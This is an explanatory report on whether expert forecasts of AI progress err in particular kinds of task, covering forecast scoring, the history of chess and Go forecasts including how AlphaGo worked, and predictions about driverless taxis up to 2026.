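# Do Expert Surprises About AI Progress Cluster in Particular Kinds of Capability?

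## How a surprise about AI progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have predicted their field's progress since the 1950s, and many of their predictions expected too little or too much. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A panel of proven forecasters had given this a 2.3% chance in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Progress on driverless cars, by contrast, was slower than predicted. Forecasts from the 2010s put them in common use by about 2020, but the experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expect their deployment to be limited even in 2030. This report asks whether such errors are more or less random, or whether they are concentrated in particular kinds of task and lean in one direction. The answer matters for safety because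 governments and AI companies plan around estimates of when AI will be able to do dangerous things.

Most of the systems that have surprised forecasters since about 2019 are language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. During this learning, called training, the program works through examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which the program tries something and receives a reward for a good result or a penalty for a bad one. Compute means the computing resources used, mainly chips, and the amount used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers track the results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A milestone is a specific task that AI either has or has not yet achieved, such as the olympiad gold.

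### Three things that people call a surprise

The best evidence of a surprise is a recorded forecast, a prediction with a date or a probability that somebody wrote down before anyone knew the outcome. In the strict sense, a surprise is an outcome at least as extreme as one to which a recorded forecast gave a probability of 10% or less. The 10% line is a convention, and a result can count as a surprise for one group of forecasters but not another. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) had given a probability of 7.2% to the score AI achieved on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. Specialists had given it 25%. By this definition the score surprised only the superforecasters, so it makes little sense to call a result surprising without naming whom it surprised.

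Unforecast abilities, those that appeared without anyone having asked for a forecast, are weaker evidence. For example, language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers call such jumps emergent capabilities and still disagree about how unpredictable they are. Without a forecast, we can't know whether a competent forecaster would have given an ability a 5% or a 60% chance of appearing. Abilities that nobody asked about and that never appeared also go unrecorded, so a list of unforecast abilities can include only cases where AI did more than people had in mind.

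Surprise reported afterwards is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because memory distorts it in two opposing ways. Under hindsight bias, people who know how something turned out remember it as more predictable than they found it at the time, so they understate their surprise. But people also recall vivid events more easily, so a machine beating a champion comes to mind more readily than a benchmark score rising on schedule. Much writing on AI mixes this evidence with recorded forecasts, which are more reliable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade". Some of its support comes from a forecasting contest with recorded probabilities. Elsewhere it describes a test on which models had improved only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, "leading many to expect" that real progress would take years. An expectation like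 that counts as a recorded forecast only if someone put a number or a date on it.

### Placing an outcome in a forecast

Suppose a forecaster predicts, in January, the best score any AI will reach on some benchmark by December. She thinks there is a 10% chance it will be below 40, a 50% chance it will be below 55, and a 10% chance it will be above 70. In December the best score is 74. This is in the top tenth of her distribution, so it counts as a surprise.

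Statisticians generalise this by calculating how much probability the forecaster had placed at or below the value that occurred. This is F(x), where F is her cumulative distribution and x is the outcome, and for the score of 74 it is somewhere above 0.9. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, note that an ideal forecaster's values of F(x) spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that over a long run a tenth of outcomes land in each tenth of the forecast distribution. An uneven spread therefore shows that something is wrong with the forecasts, but passing this test doesn't prove them good. In their simulation, a weather forecaster passed by issuing the long-run average distribution every day, ignoring the current state of the atmosphere. They therefore also assess sharpness, the narrowness of the forecast, and prefer the sharpest forecasts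 among those that agree with the outcomes.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The definition is easy to apply to yes-or-no questions. If a calibrated person gives each of many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

The Brier score combines calibration and informativeness in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Our forecaster gave a 10% chance to a score above 70, and it happened, so her squared difference on that question is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Suppose she also gave 10% to nine other events, and none of them happened. Each adds (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, so her Brier score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09. Her calibration is perfect, since one event in ten happened.

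Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early experiments, set out a way of splitting the score into parts. For yes-or-no questions it comes to

B = c(1 − c) + average of (r − c_r)² − average of (c_r − c)²

where c is the share of all the events that happened, r is a probability the forecaster used, and c_r is the share that happened among the events to which she gave r. The opening term depends only on the questions. The middle term measures miscalibration, and the last one, resolution, measures how well she told likely events from unlikely ones. Here are her ten questions again, with three imaginary rivals.

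| Forecasts on ten questions, one of which comes true | Questions | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every question | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1% on every question | 0.09 | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.0981 |
| 50% on every question | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% on the event that happens, 10% on the rest | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The rival who said 1% throughout was ten times too low, yet her Brier score is barely worse than the perfectly calibrated forecaster's. When most events on a list fail to happen, a forecaster can badly underestimate the rare ones and still score well. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that someone can forecast the kind of milestone that worries safety researchers.

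### Direction, and why one miss says little

Squaring the gap removes its sign, so the direction of the error must be recorded separately. An underestimate is a forecast of slower progress than occurred, and an overestimate is a forecast of faster progress. A predicted date that turns out too late is an underestimate of progress, even though the date itself was an overestimate.

The distinction matters because people are surprised more often than they should be on almost any topic. Experimenters have repeatedly asked subjects for ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, and Lichtenstein and colleagues found that 20 to 50% of the true values fell outside. In one of the studies they review, each question came with a run of past data. Copying the lowest and highest past values would have produced no surprises on most questions, but 42% of the true values fell outside the subjects'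 ranges. People seem to do better with less extreme ranges. In another experiment, 24% of the answers fell outside the middle 80% of the forecasts, where 20% should have. Some weather forecasters, who have years of daily practice, do well, but AI forecasters may wait years to learn the outcome of a single question.

A high rate of surprise among AI forecasters could mean only that their ranges were too narrow, as people's ranges generally are. Narrow ranges produce misses at both ends, whereas a tendency to underestimate AI would produce misses mostly at the fast end. In practice, misses occur at both ends. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting website Metaculus in 2019, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto found that when a forecast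 was too bullish, the outcome was more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of the forecast distribution than between the 10th percentile and the median. The direction of the misses can also vary within a single survey. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the pooled forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

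The forecasters who gave AI so little chance of winning olympiad gold were too optimistic about green technology, so temperament alone doesn't explain the direction of their errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50.

One missed forecast is weak evidence of poor judgement. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that a statement given a probability of 0.7 can prove false without invalidating the judgement, but that something is wrong if only 25 of 10,000 independent statements given 0.7 prove true. Real collections of AI forecasts are far smaller than that. With ten independent and perfectly calibrated forecasts, the chance that at least one outcome lands in the top tenth of its predicted range is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The chance of three or more is about 7%, so three would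 begin to look like a pattern. But AI forecasts are seldom independent. If one new training method raises scores on five benchmarks in the same year, the five misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

### What selection and wording do to the record

If perfectly calibrated forecasters make 100 forecasts, about ten outcomes will land in the top tenth of the forecast distributions, where AI did much better than expected, and about ten in the bottom tenth. Luck alone could make either group as small as four or as large as sixteen. The other eighty are unremarkable, so people rarely write about them. A writer who remembers only the ten fast cases could accurately report ten underestimates and conclude that experts always underrate AI. Another writer could use the ten slow cases to argue the opposite, and both would be wrong because the forecasters were perfectly calibrated.

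In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict AI progress on four benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the contest as covering only two, on both of which AI far exceeded the predictions. On the other two, the results were different. AI scored 75.3% on recognising actions in video, close to the predicted 73.0%, and it made less progress than the forecasters expected on resisting deliberately altered images. The two large underestimates are real, but the claim that AI consistently exceeds forecasts is harder to defend when all four results are included.

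The obvious remedy is to count every question in a set fixed in advance. Tournaments allow this, but a subtler bias remains while some questions are still open. A question resolves when its outcome is decided under rules set beforehand. A question about when AI will reach a milestone can resolve as soon as AI reaches it, but may stay open for years if AI doesn't. An early tally will therefore tend to contain too many underestimates of AI progress. The tournament with the olympiad question had 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis covers the 38 with known outcomes.

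The wording of a question also matters, more than one might guess. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the survey team does not know why they are 69 years apart. The occupation question followed several others about particular jobs, which may have brought difficulties to mind.

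The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Some respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, while others gave probabilities for fixed years. For machines that outdo people at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. An event in the 2040s might count as early or as roughly on time, depending on which half of the sample one quotes. A ten-year gap between a forecast and an outcome is weak evidence of bias if a change of wording could have produced it.

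### Four ways of dividing the tasks

If the errors do cluster, there are at least four lines along which they might.

One distinction is whether a task is checkable, meaning that a program or a fixed rule can mark an answer right or wrong quickly and cheaply. Developers use these marks as the reward in reinforcement learning, so they can train a model on mathematics or programming at great length without people marking its answers. Forecasters who thought progress would come mainly from bigger models and more text may have underestimated how fast models could improve on checkable tasks.

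Another distinction is between symbolic tasks, done in words, numbers or code, and physical ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. Even in the fastest, AI largely lags behind people at physical work, except where developers built a system for the particular job. The difficulty is transferring skill from one physical task to another.

A forecaster could also predict a system's test score correctly but badly misjudge its practical effects. A model that gets 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software. Medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and doctor training.

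Finally, some questions concern a score that climbs gradually, and others an all-or-nothing milestone. Forecasters can extend the trend of a score, but milestones are harder to predict because a small improvement on each step of a task can greatly increase how often a model completes the whole task. For example, if a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it completes the task about 35% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the task about 90% of the time.

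The olympiad and the driverless car differ in nearly all these respects, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Tasks that combine these features in less usual ways are more useful. Grace and colleagues asked about a two-legged robot winning a five-kilometre race through a city, which is a physical task but can be checked with a stopwatch. They also asked about writing a best-selling novel, which is purely symbolic, but no program can judge from a manuscript whether it will be a best-seller.

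## Chess and Go, 1957 to 2017

One of the first forecasts of AI progress with a deadline was about chess. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" unless the rules barred it from competing. They had little evidence to base this on. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the forecast and Simon's account of the machines of the day, one of which played decent checkers while several others knew the basics of chess.

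In May 1997, forty years after Simon and Newell's prediction, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. A single match doesn't settle which side is stronger, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives 2006 as the year when the highest machine rating passed the highest human one. Simon and Newell's prediction was 30 or 39 years too early, depending on which date one uses.

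Later forecasters of chess had an easier job, because they had ratings to work with. On the Elo scale, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cites an estimate that the best chess programs had gained about 40 points a year since 1960, and finds a fairly smooth 50 a year between 1985 and 2007. Part of the reason is mechanical. Chess programs look ahead through a tree of possible moves, and a computer six times faster can search about one level deeper. In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other and found that each extra level added around 200 points, until the gains began to shrink at a rating of about 2,000. By the 1980s a forecaster could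 extend a line on a graph. Simon and Newell had no line to extend.

### Old forecasts of human-level AI

The chess forecast is famous partly because it failed, so it is a poor guide to early predictions in general. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with abilities comparable to a person's. Gaps of fifty years between these dates were common, but 34 of the 95 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The data gave little support to the popular theory that people predict AI for the end of their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be used to test it fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

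The paper's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts make much the same predictions, came from a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column for whether the prediction rested on expert authority, which put some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. In Armstrong's recount, 54% of the predictions by people working on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

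Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions had already failed, and that these looked much like the rest. This is weaker evidence against the predictions than it seems, because a prediction can fail only once its date has passed, so the failures all came from people who expected AI fairly soon. Since human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, no prediction in the database could yet have been shown to be too late. AI Impacts, which has reviewed the same material, suspects that the predictions do lean towards early dates, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and to publish, but still considers them potentially fairly informative.

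The 2012 paper's distinction between grind and insight is more useful. People are reasonably good at estimating how long a known kind of work will take, but much worse at estimating when somebody will have a new idea. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), which examines five predictions, also concludes that models outperform expert judgement. Go is a good test of both claims because it has dated forecasts, a measured trend and a clear outcome.

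### Why Go was harder than chess

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 80 moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures for Go of about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 moves per game. That makes roughly 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³, possible sequences of moves in chess and 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, in Go.

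Go was harder for computers than chess both because its game tree is larger and because its positions are harder to score. No computer can search either game's tree to the end, so a chess program stops after some number of moves and scores the position with a formula. Counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. In Go, the stones are all alike, and the worth of a group depends on whether the opponent can capture it, perhaps fifty moves later. Nobody managed to write a fast formula for that. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, said in 1997 that brute-force search was worthless for the game.

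Go ranks and handicaps show how far behind the programs were. Amateurs rise from 30 kyu to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to 7 dan, and professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. A weaker player starts with extra stones, about one for each amateur rank of difference. In November 1997, six months after Deep Blue's win, the program HandTalk won two of three games against young trainee professionals, but with an 11-stone head start. According to the game list on computer-go.info, a website about matches between people and programs, the winning programs of the next three years lost all nine of their games with nine-stone head starts. Nobody won the sponsor's prize of 40 million Taiwanese dollars for beating the trainees without a head start.

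Extra processing power had little effect on Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

### Scoring positions with random games

A method called Monte Carlo tree search changed computer Go in 2006. To score a position, the program plays the game to the end thousands of times with random or nearly random moves and counts how often each side wins, so it needs no formula for a good position. It also keeps a tree of the moves it has tried. It plays more games through the moves that have done well and occasionally tries a neglected one, so its estimates improve as it plays. Extra processors can play extra games at the same time. For this reason, the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* credits the method with letting programmers benefit again from Moore's Law, the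 steady growth in chip power.

In August 2008 the Go program MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, used a nine-stone head start to beat an 8-dan professional. Another program, Zen, reached 3 dan on an online server in 2010. In March 2012 it beat the 9-dan professional Masaki Takemiya, once with a five-stone head start and once with four. Then the record against top players stalled. Programs that beat 9-dan professionals in 2013 and 2014 still needed four stones, and in March 2015 Crazy Stone, another leading program, had a three-stone head start against Cho Chikun and lost.

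### What people predicted for Go

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go enthusiast | Perhaps 100 years or more until a computer beats humans | 19 years |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of Deep Blue | About 10 years | 9 years |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, extending the trend in program strength | Superhuman play in 4 years | 5 years |
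| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | Maybe 10 years until a win without a handicap | 2 years |
| Early 2015 | Michael Bowling, researcher on game-playing AI | At most 5 years to superhuman play | 1 to 2 years |

The last column measures time up to March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. For strictly superhuman play, 2017 is a safer date.

Hut's forecast is the most famous of these and the least expert. He told a New York Times reporter that it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. The reporter recalls the remark in *Recognising artifice artificial intelligence*, which Deccan Herald reprinted after the Lee match.

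Coulom's forecast matters more, because he had written one of the best programs in the world. Alan Levinovitz, reporting for Wired, asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions. The article appeared on 12 May 2014 (American Go E-Journal, *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"*, 2014). Levinovitz thought the caveat wise because Hsu had also predicted about ten years in 2007, though Hsu's forecast turned out to be nearly right.

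Bowling's forecast is weaker evidence than the others because it comes from a conversation that Brundage, a researcher on AI forecasting, recalled after AlphaGo's first victory. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), Brundage also recalled telling people on Twitter before that victory that Coulom was too pessimistic. He knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on Go.

In a sentence that shaped how people remember AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had believed a win over a professional to be at least a decade away. They cited three works, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. Anyone who predicted in 2000 or 2002 that the win was at least ten years away was correct. Only the 2014 work, Levinovitz's article, could support the idea that experts were surprised, and its forecast came from Coulom, who qualified it with "maybe".

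It isn't clear that AlphaGo was a surprise by the 10% standard either. Coulom gave no probability. If he meant an even chance of a win within ten years, with the same chance each year, then the probability of a win within two years was 1 − 0.5^(2/10), or about 13%. Treating Hut's hundred years the same way gives 12% for a win within 19 years. Either man may have thought an early win less likely than that, but the record doesn't show it.

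Chess and Go are the same kind of task, since both are symbolic and have a fixed rule for who wins. Yet the famous chess forecast predicted success decades too early and the famous Go forecasts predicted it too late, so the kind of task can't by itself explain the direction of the errors.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought in 2014, built AlphaGo around two kinds of neural network, which are programs made of layers of adjustable connections. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, which the search uses to focus on the most promising moves. A value network scores positions for the search by estimating who will win. Go programmers had never managed to write a scoring method by hand.

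Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 online games. It chose the same move as the human 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. They then improved a copy of the network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against its own earlier versions, and training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

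The team trained the value network last, at first on complete human games. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated over 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each, which brought the error to 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

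In play, AlphaGo combines the networks with Monte Carlo tree search by repeating one cycle many times. It starts at the current position and follows the tree of moves it has already examined. At each step it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result so far of the lines that run through the move, P is the probability the policy network gives the move, and N is the number of earlier visits. Suppose two moves have the same Q. The first has P = 0.4 and seven visits, so its bonus is proportional to 0.4/8, or 0.05. The second has P = 0.1 and no visits, so its bonus is proportional to 0.1, and the search tries the second move next.

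AlphaGo scores a position at the edge of the tree in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, v. A much cruder policy, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network, also plays the game to the end. The result, z, is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The score is the average of v and z. AlphaGo uses it to update Q and N for every move on the path, then starts the next cycle. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

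Unexpectedly, the network trained to imitate people worked better inside the search than the stronger one trained by reinforcement learning through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

### The matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, and won all five formal games. Fan won two of the five informal games, which allowed less time per move. Deep Blue had examined thousands of times more positions against Kasparov than AlphaGo did in this match. DeepMind announced the result in late January 2016, and the president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength", though this comment only shows surprise reported after the event.

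AlphaGo's next opponent, Lee Sedol, was far stronger. He was a 9-dan professional with a rating of about 3,500, and he said he could beat AlphaGo. The published ratings supported his claim. Silver and colleagues rated the version that had played Fan at 3,140. A player 360 points behind should win about 11% of games, and so has only about a 1% chance of winning a five-game match.

But AlphaGo was still improving. The day before the match, Brundage wrote that it had a very good chance of winning. He had extrapolated the measured relation between computing power and rating from two seconds of calculation per move to about five minutes, which brought AlphaGo roughly to Lee's level. DeepMind was also working on the program itself, with Fan's help. AlphaGo won the match 4–1 in March 2016. Brundage gave no probability, so nobody can score his forecast, but his simple extrapolation did better here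 than the judgement of one of the world's best players.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

A result can arrive earlier than experts expected and still be on trend if the experts weren't following the trend. Grace's 2013 study, which predates AlphaGo, found that Go programs had improved by about one stone, or one dan rank, a year on several measures, although not smoothly. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank with about 230 Elo points. The table uses these two figures to convert AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in their tests, into years of progress.

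| Program | Hardware | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone (2015) | 32 CPUs | 1,929 | – | – |
| AlphaGo, one graphics chip | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2,181 | 252 | 1.1 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 961 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 | 1,211 | 5.3 |

On the bottom row, AlphaGo was about five years ahead of schedule. Handicap games support a gap of roughly this size. The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it a four-stone head start. Other programs were also well behind. Eight days after the Lee match ended, Zen needed a three-stone head start to beat a 9-dan professional in Tokyo, and Facebook's DarkForest lost with the same advantage. Chess had seen nothing comparable in recent decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in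 chess AI* found one notable jump between 1984 and 2018, equal to four years of progress.

Brundage argues for the other reading, that much of the gap came from resources. He notes that AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone when it ran on a single graphics chip (GPU). "Slightly" understates the difference a little, since a 252-point lead means winning about 81% of games, and AlphaGo had two seconds a move in that test while Crazy Stone had five. Still, going from one GPU to eight added another 700 points without any change in the method. Training also took 50 GPUs for about a month in all, while most AI results had until recently used between one and eight, according to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*.

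AlphaGo's team was also unusually large. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on it, whereas individuals, pairs and university groups had written nearly all the earlier programs. Progress by hobbyists and academics was therefore a poor basis for predicting what a large company could do. According to one participant, game-AI experts at a meeting about a year earlier generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar firm could speed up progress in Go. Other programmers were also adding neural networks. DarkForest, the work of one or two people, had gained two or three ranks within a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016.

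Hardware is only a partial explanation, though. In 2008, MoGo ran on a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores, although they were slower than AlphaGo's, and it still needed a nine-stone handicap against a professional. When Silver and colleagues replaced both of AlphaGo's networks with simple pattern-matching and kept the 48 CPUs, its rating fell to 1,457, well below Crazy Stone's. The graphics chips were valuable because AlphaGo had networks to run on them. Even with the networks, going from 8 graphics chips to 280 added only 278 points. This fits the observation in *Performance trends in AI* (Constantin, 2017) that exponential growth in hardware produced at best linear growth in rating. New methods and new resources both mattered, and because each depended on the other, there is no clean way to divide the credit.

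Whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend also depends on where the extrapolation starts. In March 2012 Zen beat a 9-dan professional with a four-stone handicap. If programs gained one stone a year from then, they would have reached an even game in 2016, the year of the Lee match. In March 2015 programs still needed four stones, which gives 2019 at the same rate. AlphaGo was therefore roughly on the trend from 2012 and about three years ahead of the trend from 2015. Both dates are closer than Coulom's forecast of 2024. Yamashita's 2011 extrapolation was only a year out, even though he could not have known about AlphaGo's methods.

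People argued over this because a sudden jump in Go might be a sign of sudden jumps in AI generally. According to the notes in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, the economist Robin Hanson gives the Go result little weight as evidence because he sees Go as a narrow technology, unlike a city or a country, which has to do well at many tasks at once. The notes also raise the question of whether Go would have jumped if there had been money in it. The jump would probably have been smaller, because well-funded teams would have started sooner and improved their programs in smaller steps. If so, sudden gains are most likely on tasks that few people have worked on and that a well-funded newcomer can take up quickly.

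In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. Brundage had left open how much the program depended on its library of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which appeared that October, learned from self-play alone. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) reports that it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke, a lead of about 360 Elo points. This showed that human examples were unnecessary, at least in a game whose rules determine the winner.

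## Self-driving cars, radiology and robots, 2012 to 2026

Driving, reading medical scans and doing housework differ from Go in that they have no fixed rule for success and mistakes can hurt people. The best-known forecasts in all three fields overestimated AI progress.

### Promises of driverless cars

In September 2012, when California opened its roads to self-driving cars, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the public would be able to use them within five years. Executives at other companies soon made much larger promises, with dates attached. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reproduces a 2017 snapshot of twenty dated forecasts by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. The table lists some well-known forecasts from the period, including two by Brooks.

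| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Public use within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| 2016 | Ford | Large numbers of driverless cars in ride-hailing by 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, president of Lyft | Most Lyft rides driverless within five years | Driverless cars made 0.27% of all US ride-hailing trips in late 2024 |
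| 2018 | Rodney Brooks | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028 | 14 cities by September 2026 |
| 2018 | Rodney Brooks | Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, even in part of one city, no earlier than 2032 | Waymo had something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had a few dozen in Austin in late 2025, with safety monitors |

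Brin was only about three years out, because he forecast just that members of the public could take a ride, whereas the later executives promised driverless cars in large numbers. The executives also had investors to win over, so their dates are poorer evidence of informed opinion than a survey would be. But analysts with less reason to promote the technology were also too optimistic. Goldman Sachs' *Partially autonomous cars forecast to comprise 10 percent of new vehicle sales* acknowledges that the higher levels of automation arrived more slowly than the bank's researchers had forecast in 2022.

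Brooks, a prominent sceptic, mostly made forecasts that something would not happen before a given year. Such forecasts fail only if the event comes early, and they count as correct if it never happens. He forecast that driverless taxis would not offer free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032, and he was wrong by eight years. Brooks objects that people still help Waymo's cars remotely, and that the cars are more limited than human drivers in where they stop. Both points are fair, but passengers were crossing San Francisco with nobody at the wheel long before 2032, so he underestimated progress.

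### Driverless taxis in late 2026

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* reports 3,576 driverless taxi trips in the city in March 2022 and 400,731 in December 2024. Waymo's main rival was Cruise, a service owned by General Motors. General Motors suspended it in 2023, after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along the road, and disbanded it a year later.

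Waymo's paid rides doubled from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. In January 2026, Brooks thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten US cities by the end of the year. It reached ten by March and 14 in September, when it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Outside the United States, most commercial services are in China, though Dubai and Abu Dhabi also have them, according to the IEA's *Autonomous vehicles*.

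Passengers have adopted self-driving cars quickly where enough cars are available. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) reports that Waymo had 27% of the San Francisco market in mid-2025, ahead of Lyft.

### A forecast for 2027

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked 339 experts what percentage of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 2030 would be in vehicles of "Level 4" or above. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines Level 4 as driving that needs no human intervention while the system is on, though the system may work only in certain places or weather. The experts, who were shown that the figure for late 2024 was 0.27%, gave median forecasts of 7.3% for 2027 and 20% for 2030.

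Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also worked on the study, gave 2.2% and 17.3%. He explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis suggested that the share was doubling every year, which gives

0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% for 2027, and 0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3% for 2030.

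He then considered how he might be wrong. The share could grow faster if regulators were lenient and Tesla turned its existing cars into driverless taxis all at once. It could grow more slowly if an accident caused a political backlash, and even one year without growth would change the result a great deal. He suspected that other panellists had paid too little attention to the factories, capital and city-by-city permissions that an expansion needs.

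To reach the experts' 7.3%, the share had to triple every year for three years. That was conceivable, because Waymo's annual rides more than tripled in 2025, to 15 million, according to Waymo (2026). Oddly, the experts' medians then imply growth of only about 40% a year from 2027 to 2030.

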